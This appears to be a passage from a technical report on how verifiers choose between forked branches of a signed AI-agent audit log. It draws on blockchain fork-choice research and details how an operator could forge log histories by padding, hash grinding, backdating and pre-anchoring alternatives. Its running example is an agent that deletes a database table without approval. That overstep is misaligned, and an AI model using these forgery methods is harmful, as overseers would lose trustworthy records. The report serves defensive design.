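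The presumption has little practical effect. The specification suspends both branches anyway, because Alex and colleagues accept that a verifier cannot tell which branch is genuine without the operator's help.

Their wording also does not settle some cases. Suppose branch A has anchors at 10:05 and 12:00, and branch B has anchors at 10:06 and 10:07. A has the earlier first anchor, but B has the earlier second one. A rule that always gives an answer could compare, for each branch, only the earliest anchor that covers the branch's first differing record. A branch without such an anchor would rank last.

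The anchors should also be of the same kind. Alex and colleagues recommend getting a timestamp from an authority for every event and a Bitcoin anchor once a day. If one branch had only the daily anchor and a second had immediate timestamps, the second could be chosen even if its recorder wrote it hours after the first.

Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this problem by having every recorder use a single register on a blockchain, where the earlier of two anchors for the same batch is canonical. The blockchain orders all its transactions, so clock times do not matter. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Sidetree v1.0.1*, a specification for identity systems, likewise defines "anchor time" as a position in the anchoring system's order. On Bitcoin, this is the order of blocks and of the transactions within them.

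Verifiers should still wait before relying on a new anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a reorganisation of the blockchain, in which participants replace some recent blocks, could undermine the guarantees. It might reverse the order of two anchors. Once the blockchain settles, anyone who looks up the same recorder in the same register will get the same result.

Choosing the branch with the earliest anchor helps because nobody can backdate an anchor, but an operator who prepares both branches in advance can still anchor the false one first.

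### Most witnesses

Another rule is to choose the branch that more independent parties have signed. *Gruut* (2018) describes a public ledger in which participants called mergers build blocks and collect signatures for them. If two chains compete, mergers follow the one with more accumulated signatures because more people have supported it.

Adding up the signatures on every record in a branch favours long branches. Ten records with one signature each would outscore three records with three signatures each, by ten to nine. For an agent's log, counting the different witnesses that have signed a head after the fork point makes more sense. The verifiers also need an agreed list of witnesses, because an operator could otherwise create as many as it liked. Two verifiers with the same records can still get different results if one has not received all the signatures, so they need to pool signatures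 as well as records.

Choosing a branch by length can conflict with choosing it by witnesses. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017) deals with a similar conflict on a blockchain where participants called validators put down deposits and vote on certain blocks, called checkpoints. If validators always built on the longest chain, they could become unable to finalise anything more on it unless some of them sacrificed their deposits. The paper therefore proposes that they follow the chain with the highest checkpoint that has enough votes.

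An agent's log could get stuck for a similar reason. A witness signs a head only if it extends the last head that the witness signed. If three witnesses have signed heads on branch A and the verifiers choose branch B as canonical because it is longer, those three can never sign a head on B without breaking this rule.

### Key priority within a time window

In did:plc, the winning branch depends on the authority of the account's keys. Each account has one to five rotation keys, which can sign changes to the account and are listed in descending order of authority. A central directory receives and timestamps each change. According to *Rust and WASM did-method-plc tools and structures*, independent software that can display did:plc forks, the change that arrives first stands by default. The holder of a key with higher authority can overrule it by signing a new change that names an earlier record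 as its predecessor. This discards every change that previously followed that record. The new change must arrive within 72 hours of the change it overrules.

Suppose a thief uses a key of lower authority to take over an account at 09:00 on Monday. The owner has until 09:00 on Thursday to reverse this with a higher key, after which the thief's change stands. Many users would not have this remedy, however. AT Protocol's *account recovery* explains that the company hosting an account holds its only rotation key by default, and users have to add their own.

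An honest operator could use this design for an agent's log by giving the recorder a lower-authority key and keeping a higher-authority key offline. If someone stole the recorder's key and started a new branch, the operator could overrule that branch with the offline key. The design does not restrain a dishonest operator, who holds both keys and could discard up to three days of genuine records.

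The result depends on the directory's timestamps, which are not part of the signed records. If the overruling change arrived close to the 72-hour limit, a second directory that received it a few minutes later could reach the opposite result. PLC Directory acknowledges that the server could also present the wrong branch after a fork. As a safeguard, the server publishes the discarded changes and their timestamps so that anyone can check how it applied the rule, though they still have to trust that the timestamps are correct.

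### The rules applied to the two branches

In the database example, suppose branch A received its first post-fork anchor at 10:05 and branch B received its first at 10:20. Three witnesses have signed A and one has signed B. The table shows which branch each criterion selects and what else the result depends on besides the records.

| Criterion | Branch A | Branch B | Selected | What else the result depends on |
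|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest length | 6 records | 7 records | B | nothing |
| Smallest hash of the first differing record | 9c... | 3f... | B | nothing |
| Seniority of the author | same key | same key | tie | nothing, if the log lists its authors |
| Earliest anchor | 10:05 | 10:20 | A | the anchors in an agreed register |
| Most witnesses | 3 | 1 | A | the signatures that the verifiers have pooled |
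| Key priority within 72 hours | same key | same key | whichever the directory received first | the directory's timestamps |
| First seen | the regulator's first copy | the insurer's first copy | A for the regulator, B for the insurer | the order in which each verifier received the branches |

The length, smallest-hash and seniority rules depend only on the set of branches. So do the earliest-anchor and most-witnesses rules, if verifiers treat the anchors and signatures as part of each branch. The key-priority rule depends on one outside source, the directory, so verifiers who rely on the same directory will agree. Only the first-seen rule depends on which branch each verifier saw first.

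The layered rules of Algorand and Robust Round Robin would both select B. Both compare length first, and the branches differ in length, so the later criteria would not apply.

### Why agreement does not establish the truth

If the regulator and the insurer choose a branch by length, they will agree that the agent deleted the table without asking. If they choose by earliest anchor, they will agree that it asked for approval, received a refusal and stopped. Both rules produce agreement from the same log and evidence, but the two accounts contradict each other, so at least one is false.

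Under the smallest-hash rule, every verifier selects the same branch, but that branch can be false. If one branch is true and the other false, and nobody has manipulated the hashes, the rule has an even chance of selecting the false one.

Verifiers need a separate argument to show that the canonical branch records what really happened. For example, access logs might show that a thief obtained the signing key at 10:10. If the recorder had worked honestly until then, branch A is genuine up to the records covered by its 10:05 anchor, because the thief did not yet have the key. This argument relies on the access logs and the recorder's honesty, which are not part of the fork-choice rule. If the operator had instead invented the refusal and anchored it early, the rule would still select branch A, although the refusal it records never happened.

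Using witness signatures to choose a branch needs a similar argument, because a witness checks that a new head extends the last one it signed but does not observe the agent. Three witnesses can all work correctly and still sign a branch that falsely records the agent refusing to delete a table, when the database server's own log could show that the agent deleted it.

Sometimes both branches are accurate. After a restored backup, for example, the lost branch records what the agent did before the failure, and the new branch records what it did afterwards. Any rule that selects only one branch leaves out real events, so verifiers who want the full history have to read both.

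## How an adversary steers the choice

Writing a second branch takes substantial resources in a blockchain but almost none in an agent's log, so whoever holds the log's signing key can often decide in advance which branch a fork-choice rule will select.

### Why a long blockchain is hard to replace

*The combinatorics of the longest-chain rule* (Blum, Kiayias and colleagues, 2019) describes a longest-chain blockchain as a lottery. The winner of each draw can add a block, and a participant's chance of winning depends on its share of a scarce resource, which is computing power in Bitcoin and locked-up coins in proof-of-stake systems. If honest participants hold most of the resource, their branch grows faster than any branch an attacker can build alone.

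Let *p* be the probability that an honest participant adds the next block, and *q* = 1 − *p* the probability that the attacker does. Suppose the attacker's secret branch is one block behind, and call its chance of ever drawing level *a*. With probability *q*, the attacker wins the next draw and closes the gap at once. With probability *p*, the gap grows to two blocks, and the attacker must then make up one block twice, which has probability *a*². Therefore

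*a* = *q* + *p* *a*²

and if *q* is smaller than *p*, the solution that applies is *a* = *q*/*p*. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind has to make up one block *z* times, so its chance of ever drawing level is

(*q*/*p*)ᶻ.

An attacker who has a tenth of the computing power and is six blocks behind has a (0.1/0.9)⁶ chance of ever catching up, or about 1.9 in a million. An attacker with at least half of the computing power is certain to catch up eventually.

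The formula assumes we know how many blocks behind the attacker is. But an attacker who mined in secret while the others added those six blocks may already have a block or two of its own. Allowing for this raises the chance of a reversal to about 6 in 10,000, and the chance still falls exponentially as more blocks follow. Blum and colleagues proved that it also falls exponentially in several proof-of-stake blockchains. This was in doubt because the winner of a proof-of-stake draw can use the same win to extend several branches.

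Participants can estimate the risk from a branch they can't see. *The Finality Calculator* (Soares, 2026) does this for Filecoin, a storage network in which participants win the right to add blocks by providing disk space. Assuming an attacker controls no more than a given share of the space, a node can work out how many blocks a hidden branch is likely to contain and compare that with the blocks it has received. Under typical conditions, the chance of a reversal falls to about one in a billion within 30 rounds, or 15 minutes, whereas Filecoin's fixed threshold was 900 rounds, or seven and a half hours.

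None of this works for a log with one signing key. The key holder can write the next record on any branch at any time without winning a lottery, as if *q* were 1. Verifiers also can't estimate the length of a hidden branch, because no scarce resource limits it.

### Padding a branch

If verifiers choose the longest branch, an adversary with the key can add records to its preferred branch until that branch is the longest. At the Flight Recorder's speed of 48 microseconds per record, overtaking a lead of 10,000 records takes about half a second. By comparison, the whole Bitcoin network needs about ten weeks to add 10,000 blocks.

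Papers on three other systems for recording AI agents or workflows report similar measurements. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives the overhead of signing each operation separately, *AuditWeave* (2026) gives the overhead of a hash-chained event, and *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) signs records in batches of 256.

| System | Time per record | Time to write 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Workflows* | up to 117 µs | about 1.2 seconds |
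| Flight Recorder | 48 µs | about 0.5 seconds |
| *AuditWeave* | 22 µs | about 0.2 seconds |
| *Agent-Native Telemetry* | 0.27 µs | about 0.003 seconds |

The figures come from different machines and leave out the time it takes to invent events. The omission hardly matters here, because a rule that only counts records treats a thousand identical file reads the same as a thousand different events.

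Verifiers could count only records that someone else confirms, such as calls to a model whose provider keeps its own copy. Padding would then cost the operator money and take time. But the operator could still have the agent make thousands of pointless calls, and the rule would favour whoever paid for more of them.

### Grinding for a small hash

A rule that selects the smallest hash works like a coin toss only if each author writes one version of a record. An author can instead use grinding, which means writing many versions that differ in a harmless detail, such as the wording of a comment, and keeping the one with the smallest hash.

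If an author tries *k* versions against one random rival, there are *k* + 1 hashes, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The author owns *k* of them, so the chance of winning is

*k*/(*k* + 1).

An adversary with nine versions wins 90% of the time, and one with 999 versions wins 99.9% of the time. At 48 microseconds each, 999 versions take about a twentieth of a second to make.

Grinding is easier to plan when the adversary already knows the rival's hash. In the database example, r4b's hash begins with 3f, so it is smaller than about three quarters of all possible hashes. Each new version of r4a therefore has about a one in four chance of getting a smaller hash, and 20 versions have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one.

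*Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (Mirzaei, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested grinding on AlephBFT, a blockchain protocol in which a hash helps to decide whose block leads each round. The attacker privately prepared several valid blocks and published the one that would give it the best position. This raised its success rate in contests over order by 46.5 percentage points. The success rate ranged from 0.4% to 96% across three values of the seed that determines which hash wins, because an attacker who doesn't know the seed can't aim for the winning hash.

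One defence is to hash only values that the author cannot choose. *On the (in)security of Proofs-of-Space based Longest-Chain Blockchains* (Baig and Pietrzak, 2025) describes how the Spacemint blockchain design does this by splitting its chain in two. One part contains only values that the protocol fixes, and the draws use only that part. The other part holds transactions and timestamps, which an author can vary. This defence doesn't transfer well to a forked log, because the values that the author of r4a and r4b could not choose, the position and the previous digest, are the same on both branches.

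Another defence is to use the hash only to break ties. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on finality in Ethereum, explains that participants first compare the weight of votes behind each block and use the hash only if the weights are equal. An attacker who grinds a hash still needs enough votes to create a tie. In a log with one signer, the operator can usually create the tie too, for example by padding the shorter branch until the lengths match.

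### Backdating and anchoring in advance

A rule that prefers the earliest timestamp is even easier to manipulate, because the recorder sets the clock. An operator can write r4a in the afternoon and date it 10:04.

Mirzaei and colleagues changed another protocol, Mysticeti, so that it ordered blocks from the same round by the times their authors gave. An early time helped an attacker win a comparison within the round, but the timestamp attack the researchers had been studying needed a late one, so the attacker could not gain both advantages. An agent's log does not impose this tradeoff on an attacker unless its designer adds it.

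Outside evidence can narrow down when a record was written. If a record contains a random number that a public service released at 10:00, and an anchor covers the record at 10:05, the recorder must have written it between 10:00 and 10:05. The recorder can still claim any time within those five minutes.

Choosing the branch with the earliest anchor avoids relying on the recorder's clock, but the operator can still prepare several histories in advance. It could write one in which a person approved the deletion, another in which the person refused, and a third in which nobody asked, then anchor all three at 10:05. Months later, it could reveal the most convenient one and never mention the others.

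Preparing more histories takes little extra work, because the operator can put the heads of a thousand histories into one Merkle tree and anchor only the root. To reveal one history, the operator supplies the ten or so hashes that link that history's head to the root. The anchor is genuine, and a verifier can't tell from the hashes that the other 999 entries are alternative histories of the same log.

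The operator can prepare only for disputes it guesses in advance. It can easily prepare for a yes-or-no approval, but it can't write a history that contains a customer's replies before it has seen them.

If a register has one slot per recorder and period, and the slot accepts only the root of the log itself, the operator cannot anchor several histories under one identity. The operator can still wait to fill the slot until it knows which history it prefers. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this tactic among the limits of their system.

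### Controlling who receives what first

In their analysis of blockchains, Blum and colleagues assume an adversary that receives every honest message before anyone else and decides, separately for each recipient, which messages to add and in what order they all arrive. Under a first-seen rule, this adversary can choose which branch each verifier accepts.

An operator can do the same without special access to the network, because it usually sends out the log itself. Verifiers could collect the log from an independent store at fixed times so that they all get the same first copy, but the operator would still decide which branch reached the store first.

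Choosing the branch with the most witness signatures has a similar weakness, because an honest witness signs whichever valid branch reaches it first. If the operator sends branch A to three of a log's five witnesses and branch B to the other two, A wins by three signatures to two, even though every witness followed its instructions.

A witness can also favor one side without breaking a rule. In one test by Mirzaei and colleagues, an attacker paid three honest participants to leave a victim's block out of the references in their own blocks, which the protocol allowed. The attacker's success rate was 16.3 percentage points above an even chance, compared with 8.2 points for four colluding attackers who paid nobody. The researchers did not estimate the price of the bribes.

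### Drawing lots

Ranking authors in advance would prevent grinding but give a lasting advantage to whoever holds the top-ranked key. Mysticeti originally ordered blocks within a round by their authors' ID numbers. With 13 participants and no attack, the participant with the lowest number won 91.1% of its contests within a round, while the one with the highest won 7.9%. Mirzaei and colleagues reduced this bias by ordering blocks by hash, or by a hash mixed with a fresh value. One attack succeeded about 76% of the time under all three orderings because it relied on when the attacker published its blocks rather than on how the protocol broke ties.

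Verifiers could base the draw on a public random number that nobody knows until after a deadline. They would compute a score for each branch from its hash and the random number, and the branch with the smallest score would win. An author could then no longer test in advance whether a record would help a branch win.

An author could still enter more than once. If an adversary submits *m* branches against one genuine branch, and each has an equal chance, the adversary wins with probability

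*m*/(*m* + 1).

With 99 branches, it wins 99% of the time. All 99 can tell the same false story and differ only in a comment.

Filecoin also uses public randomness, from a service called drand, to select who may add blocks. Soares assumes that no participant can predict or influence this randomness. A participant's chance of selection depends on the storage it has committed, so submitting more entries does not help.

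A log could allow one branch per signing key, but a thief and the genuine recorder use the same key. It could instead allow one branch per identified person or company, which would reduce the thief's chance of winning to one half if nobody helped. An operator with several cooperative subsidiaries could still submit a branch through each. The deadline matters as much as the limit on entries, since anyone who can submit a branch after the random number appears can keep generating branches until one wins.

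### Flooding verifiers with valid branches

Entering many branches also makes work for verifiers, who can't reject a valid branch without checking it. In a proof-of-work blockchain, each block must include proof that its author used computing power, so flooding verifiers with branches takes the sender a lot of computation. In an agent's log, the sender and the verifier do about the same amount of computation. *Authenticated Workflows* reports about 102 microseconds to create a signature and 89 to check one.

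A badly designed verifier does far more work than the adversary who sends it branches. Suppose a log has 10,000 signed records, and an adversary creates 1,000 branches that differ only in one record added at the end. Signing those records takes about a tenth of a second. A verifier that checks every branch from r0 onward must check about ten million signatures, which takes about 15 minutes. If it stores which records it has checked, it needs to check the original 10,000 only once, and the 1,000 new signatures take less than a tenth of a second.

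Remembering records does not help against long branches that share little of their history. It also does not reduce the advantage a sender gains by sending the same flood to many verifiers, since each must check it separately.

Verifiers could set a maximum number of branches, but an adversary might fill every place before the genuine branch arrived. Verifiers could also charge a fee or require a deposit, which would discourage flooding but could exclude an honest party with little money. Two conflicting records are enough to prove that the signer equivocated, so verifiers need to read more only if they also want the rule to select a branch from the full set.

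### Releasing a branch late

An adversary can gain more from a high-ranking branch by hiding it at first. In the database example, the operator might give everyone branch A, in which the agent asks for approval and accepts the refusal. The insurer renews the operator's policy based on that history. The operator then claims compensation for the missing table and releases branch B, in which the agent deleted it. B is longer and has the smaller hash, so verifiers who correctly accepted A now correctly replace it with B under either rule.

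The rule for choosing the canonical branch affects how long an adversary can wait before releasing a hidden branch. Under a length rule, the hidden branch must be longer than the public one when it is released, but the adversary can add the missing records just before then. Under a rule that compares the hashes of the first differing records, a hidden branch never loses its rank, so an operator that has found a version of r4 with an exceptionally small hash could keep it for years and use it when needed.

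In a blockchain, late release lets a buyer spend the same money twice. The buyer pays for goods on the public branch, receives them, and then publishes a longer branch that omits the payment. The catch-up formula gives the probability that the buyer can produce this longer branch, which is low for someone with little computing power.

### Selfish mining and a defence against it

Bitcoin miners can also profit from withholding blocks without reversing a payment. Bitcoin Optech's *Selfish mining* traces this attack to a public description in 2010 and its name to a 2013 paper. Sakurai and Shudo (2024), in *Tie-Breaking Rule Based on Partial Proof of Work in a Blockchain*, explain how it works:

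1. The attacker finds a block and keeps it secret while mining the next one.
2. If another miner publishes a block first, the attacker immediately publishes the secret one. The two branches are now equally long, and miners split between them.
3. If the attacker finds further blocks first, it waits until its lead shrinks to one block and then publishes its whole branch. The other miners' blocks lose their place and their rewards.

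The attacker's own rewards may fall at first, but its share of all rewards rises because it makes others waste more work than it wastes. According to *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Weinberg, 2023), this strategy is profitable for any miner with more than a third of the computing power, and sometimes for smaller miners. One objection is that users can detect the unusual pattern of discarded blocks and may lose confidence in the currency, which would reduce the value of the attacker's rewards.

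The mining group Qubic tried a form of the attack on the cryptocurrency Monero in 2025. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) found that Qubic never held a sustained majority of the computing power and did not consistently follow the textbook strategy. Even so, other miners lost more blocks, and reorganisations of the chain became deeper.

How well selfish mining works depends partly on how miners break ties between branches. *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining Induced by Blockchain Forks* (2025) notes that Bitcoin miners follow the branch they saw first. This favours an attacker who can deliver blocks quickly. If miners choose at random instead, half of them follow the attacker's branch regardless of its speed, and selfish mining becomes profitable once the attacker has 25% of the computing power.

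Sakurai and Shudo propose that miners break ties by choosing the branch whose last block is newer, since a withheld block is older than the block it competes with. Miners write their own timestamps, so timestamps can't show which block is newer. Sakurai and Shudo instead measure time with partial proofs of work, which are near misses in the search for a block. If a near miss is 50 times easier to find than a block, the network produces about 50 for each block. Miners publish their near misses, and the block each miner is working on includes a summary of those it has received. In a tie, the branch that refers to more near misses is probably newer. An attacker can't raise its branch's count with near misses it kept secret, because in a tie other miners reject a block that refers to any near miss they have not held for long enough.

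The attacker needs about 32.2% of the computing power to profit from selfish mining if messages reach every miner within 10 seconds, and about 31.5% if they reach every miner within 20 seconds. No tie-breaking rule could raise the threshold above a third, because a miner with more than that profits even if it loses every tie.

Preferring newer blocks also creates an opportunity for an attacker to ignore a newly published block, keep mining at the same position, and publish a newer rival. Under the proposal, miners therefore consider only branches that arrive within a short window after the first. For this to work, they need to know upper limits on message delays and clock drift.

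The defence would not work for an agent's log with one signer. In Bitcoin, a newer rival block still requires a full proof of work, but the log's operator can write a newer r4 at any time, so preferring the newer branch would favour anyone who rewrites history. Only the time window would protect the log, because it rejects late branches regardless of how they rank, which makes it a form of finality rather than a better way of ranking branches.

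### Showing the losing branch first

The attacks so far exploit particular criteria. A more general one works against any public, deterministic rule, if one person can produce both branches and verifiers switch whenever a higher-ranked branch appears:

1. Write two valid branches.
2. Apply the rule to find out which one wins.
3. Publish the loser and wait until people have acted on it.
4. Publish the winner.

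Changing the rule for choosing the canonical branch only changes which branch the adversary publishes first. An adversary with ten branches could rank them by the rule in advance, publish them from lowest to highest, and make the verifiers switch branches nine times.

This guarantees a reversal, but not that a particular account of events becomes canonical. An adversary that cares which account does can pad or grind the branches until the rule selects the one it wants.

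Bitcoin developers faced a version of this problem in 2013, when someone suggested preventing selfish mining by letting the block with the lowest hash win. Harris (2013), in *Possible Solution To SM Attack*, objected that a miner who has just found a block can calculate its odds of winning before deciding what to do next. Harris proposed comparing the hashes from the other end, but withdrew the idea in a follow-up message because the miner could calculate the odds under that rule too. *A Deterministic Tiebreaker for Bitcoin Block Selection*, a later proposal for the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Cash, has the same problem. Under that proposal, whether a selfish miner would release a secret block once a competitor appears "depends on the hash".

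The miners in these discussions do not know their rival's next block, so they can only estimate their chances of winning. A rule that hashed both blocks together would prevent even that estimate. It would not hinder an operator who writes both branches, because the operator can calculate the combined hash. If the wrong branch wins, the operator can change one branch and try again, which should take only about two attempts on average.

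Public randomness stops the adversary from calculating the winner in step 2, but the adversary can wait for the random number before deciding which branches to release. Only a deadline for submissions prevents this.

Verifiers who refuse to switch branches are safe from reversals but, as under the first-seen rule, they can disagree permanently. No way of ranking the branches prevents both problems. Verifiers can avoid both only by making sure they never accept different branches.

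### What a theorem about disk space adds

Baig and Pietrzak prove that in blockchains based on proofs of space, an attacker can defeat every possible rule for choosing the canonical branch, even when honest participants always have more resources. Participants in these blockchains show that they have set aside disk space by filling it with specially computed data.

Proofs of space differ from proofs of work in two ways that help an attacker. First, an attacker who has the space can create a long chain almost instantly and invent timestamps to make it look old. Baig and Pietrzak call this bootstrapping. Second, an attacker can erase the disk and fill it with new data, so that one disk looks like several. This is called replotting, and it takes time.

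The model has three parameters. Honest participants always have *φ* times as much space as the attacker, where *φ* is greater than 1. Replotting the space takes as long as the honest chain takes to add *ρ* blocks. The honest participants' space can grow or shrink by a factor of up to 1 + *ε* with each block.

The proof compares two games:

- **In one game**, honest space rises from 1 to *φ*, falls back to 1 and then stays there for a long time. At the peak, the attacker has one unit of space. It uses this to bootstrap a long, flat chain. It then spends the long quiet period replotting, to add a fake peak at the end.
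- **In the other game**, honest space stays at 1 for a long time and then has its peak. The attacker uses the quiet period to fake a peak at the beginning of its chain. When honest space reaches its real peak, the attacker bootstraps the long, flat part.

Both games end with the same two space histories, one with an early peak and one with a late peak. The honest chain in the first game looks like the fake in the second, and vice versa. A rule has to choose one of the two histories, so it chooses the fake in one of the games.

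The fork that the attacker needs has a length on the order of

*φ*²*ρ*/*ε*.

Suppose honest participants have twice the attacker's space, replotting takes four blocks, and space changes by at most 1% per block. The full formula then gives 1,781 blocks, although an example in the paper that uses these values needs only about 1,370. Existing rules can fail sooner. With the same values, a rule that selects the chain with the most total space fails after 200 blocks if honest space keeps shrinking.

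Baig and Pietrzak also construct a rule that an attacker can defeat only with forks on the order of *φρ*/*ε*, so their attack is close to the best possible. They call the rule "a very strange one" because it looks for the largest tent-shaped rise and fall in space that fits under each chain. In the example, the proof for this rule excludes only attacks with forks shorter than 124 blocks.

The model is idealised because each block reveals exactly how much space its creators used, and the attacker controls how the space held by honest participants changes. But Baig and Pietrzak argue that the attack needs only a long period of low honest space with one sufficiently high peak, which could occur naturally.

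The theorem does not apply directly to agent logs, because several of its assumptions have no counterpart there:

| Assumption | In an agent's log with one signing key |
|---|---|
| The attacker can create a long chain at once and invent its timestamps | true, unless anchors limit the possible times |
| Replotting takes time | no counterpart, because the attacker has no resource to fake |
| Honest participants have more of the resource | false, because anyone with the key can write as much as the recorder |
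| Honest space changes over time | no counterpart |
| The rule compares only the two chains | true if verifiers use no outside evidence |

The bound on fork length therefore does not apply here, so an attacker with the signing key needs a fork of only one record rather than 1,370.

The two-game argument carries over in a simpler form. Suppose in one case the agent accepted the refusal and the operator invented branch B. In the other case, the agent deleted the table and the operator invented branch A. If the branches contain the same bytes in both cases and the verifiers have no other evidence, every deterministic rule selects the same branch in both cases and is wrong in one. The verifiers can distinguish the cases only if they have evidence that differs between them.

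Two existing blockchains avoid the theorem by removing one of the attacker's abilities. Chia prevents bootstrapping by alternating proofs of space with a computation that takes real time, so an attacker cannot create a long chain at once. Regular anchors give an agent's log similar protection. Filecoin instead requires participants to register their space and keep proving that they have it. The registered participants agree on blocks through a voting protocol. Baig and Pietrzak note that registration alone would not be enough, because an attacker could register many sets of data, delete them, and recreate them for the attack.

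## Letting only one branch be accepted

A fork-choice rule applies only after someone has produced two valid branches. The alternative is to check each new record against the log's current head and refuse any that builds on an earlier record. If the check works, verifiers never have to choose between branches.

Something has to store the current head and run the check. It could be the operator's own database, a group of witnesses, trusted hardware or a public register. The protection depends mainly on whether the operator can tamper with the stored head or keep a second one.

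### Compare-and-swap on the head

Compare-and-swap is a database operation that replaces a stored value only if it still equals the value the caller expects. Suppose two processes have both read *H*(r3) as the head of the database agent's log:

1. Process 1 asks the database to replace *H*(r3) with *H*(r4a). The stored head is still *H*(r3), so the database makes the change.
2. Process 2 asks it to replace *H*(r3) with *H*(r4b). The stored head is now *H*(r4a), so the database refuses.
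3. Process 2 reads the new head, rebuilds its record as number 5 with *H*(r4a) as the previous digest, and tries again.

A file lock like Arcaeon's has the same effect on one machine. Compare-and-swap also works across machines, as long as they share one database.

He and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, build this check into a "continuity kernel", which controls changes to the memory, tool settings and policies of a long-lived agent. Models, tools and background processes can only propose changes, and each proposal names the exact head it builds on. Slow work, such as calling a model or waiting for human approval, happens before the kernel opens a short database transaction. Inside the transaction, the kernel runs 17 checks, including whether the head has changed and whether the proposer already had permission. The permission check prevents a proposal from granting itself the permission it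 needs. The kernel then commits, rejects, quarantines or defers the proposal, and only a commit moves the head.

The kernel also prevents two other kinds of accidental fork. When an agent moves to a new machine, the kernel removes the old machine's permission to write before it activates the new one. Neither machine can write between those steps, so a crash partway through cannot leave two active writers. When someone restores old content, the kernel adds it as a new record after the current head. In the earlier backup example, the recovery record would follow record 5,000 instead of becoming a second record 4,801.

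This works only if the kernel still has the current head. If the operator restores the head's database from the same old backup, the head goes back to *H*(r4800), and the check accepts a second record 4,801.

He and Yu tested their rules with a program that explored every sequence of up to seven steps in a small model. It reached 2.8 million states, found no violations, and rejected 770,555 proposals because they named an outdated head. The test supports the logic of the rules but did not involve a real database, which could crash partway through a write.

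They also point out that the kernel may sign a receipt for a change that the database then fails to store. If a different change later succeeds on the same head, two signed receipts name the same predecessor even though the log never forked, and an auditor could mistake them for equivocation. A recorder can avoid this by releasing its signature only after the database confirms the write.

Compare-and-swap does not stop a dishonest operator from running two databases with a different head in each. He and Yu assume that every write passes through the kernel and that the signing keys are safe. Zhang makes a similar assumption for PunkGo, in which a single component commits every record.

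### Witness signatures

The operator no longer controls the check if verifiers accept a head only when enough independent witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and verifiers require *t* signatures:

1. The recorder sends each witness the new head, with proof that it extends the last head that witness signed.
2. Each witness checks the proof, saves the new head to disk, and then signs it.
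3. The recorder sends the head to the verifiers with at least *t* signatures.

To find a safe value for *t*, suppose two conflicting heads both have *t* signatures. That makes 2*t* signatures from only *n* witnesses, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses signed both heads. An honest witness never does this. If at most *f* witnesses are dishonest, a fork is therefore impossible when 2*t* − *n* is greater than *f*, or

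*t* > (*n* + *f*)/2.

If one of five witnesses may be dishonest, *t* must be greater than 3, so verifiers need four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, at least two of whom are honest.

Three signatures would not be enough. If witness 3 is dishonest, witnesses 1, 2 and 3 could sign branch A while witnesses 3, 4 and 5 sign branch B. Both branches would then have three signatures, even though each of the four honest witnesses signed only one branch.

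A higher threshold makes the log easier to halt, because dishonest witnesses can refuse to sign. The log can continue without them only if *t* is at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. With a threshold of four out of five, two dishonest witnesses could halt the log but not fork it.

*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold in a log of role changes in a fleet of robots, where a robot with a low battery might switch from deliveries to patrol. Each robot keeps its own copy of the log and signs at most one record for each position. If three robots in a fleet of ten may be dishonest, a record needs seven signatures.

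They prove that at most one record can be committed at each position if messages arrive reliably, no more than *f* robots are dishonest, and honest robots retain what they have signed. Their software keeps signed records only in RAM, so a robot that restarts may sign a second record for the same position. Verifiers must therefore count such a robot as dishonest when they choose the threshold. In the example with five witnesses, one dishonest witness and two restarted ones could give both branches four signatures. Saving the head to disk before signing prevents this, unless someone later restores the disk from an old backup.

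Qin and colleagues tested the design by running up to 100 robots as separate programs on one computer. In one test, a dishonest robot signed two conflicting records, and neither the simulated nor the real network committed a fork. In another, every honest robot received requests to sign two records for the same position, and all signed the first and refused the second. The tests did not include restarts or a network of separate machines.

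A dishonest operator can still cause a deadlock by sending different records to different witnesses first. If all five witnesses are honest, and three receive r4a first while the other two receive r4b first, neither record can get four signatures because no witness can switch. The log then stays at r3 until the witnesses follow an agreed recovery procedure, which Qin and colleagues leave to other protocols. Two colliding processes could cause the same deadlock by accident, so an honest operator should use compare-and-swap before sending anything to the witnesses.

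### Trusted counters and attested logs

Trusted hardware can enforce the rule against signing twice, even if the person who owns the hardware is dishonest. One simple design is a device with its own signing key and a counter that can only go up. TrInc, short for "trusted incrementer", is a design of this kind. For an agent's log, it could work as follows:

1. The recorder sends the device *H*(r4a).
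2. The device raises its counter from 3 to 4 and signs *H*(r4a) together with the number 4.
3. The verifier checks that record 4 has the device's signature and a counter value of 4.

If the operator then asks for a signature on *H*(r4b), the device signs it with the number 5. A verifier who receives branch B finds the wrong counter value at position 4 and rejects the branch. Holding the recorder's key does not help the operator, because the device's key never leaves the device.

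Attested Append-Only Memory (A2M) puts a whole append-only log in the trusted component. According to Zhang, adding A2M to a protocol that keeps copies of a service in agreement lets the protocol tolerate almost half of its machines being dishonest, instead of almost a third, with about 4% overhead. The gain follows from the threshold formula. If the hardware stops dishonest witnesses from signing conflicting heads, any majority can prevent a fork. Three signatures out of five would then be safe, because witness 3 could not sign both branches.

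An operator with two devices could still write a different branch with each, so verifiers have to agree on which device belongs to the log. They also need a plan for replacing a broken device, because a careless replacement could start a second branch.

*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted hardware to protect an agent's memory and tool descriptions. Its ledger runs as five copies inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are parts of a processor that isolate a program from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. Each entry contains a number and a hash of the agent's current state. The ledger accepts a new entry only if its number is one higher than the previous entry's.

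Before the agent handles a request, a guard program in another TEE checks its state:

1. It hashes the agent's current memory and tool descriptions.
2. It asks the ledger for the latest entry and includes a fresh random number, which the ledger must sign with its answer. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
3. It compares the two hashes and stops the agent if they differ or if the ledger does not answer.

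After the request, the guard adds the new hash to the ledger before it saves the changes locally.

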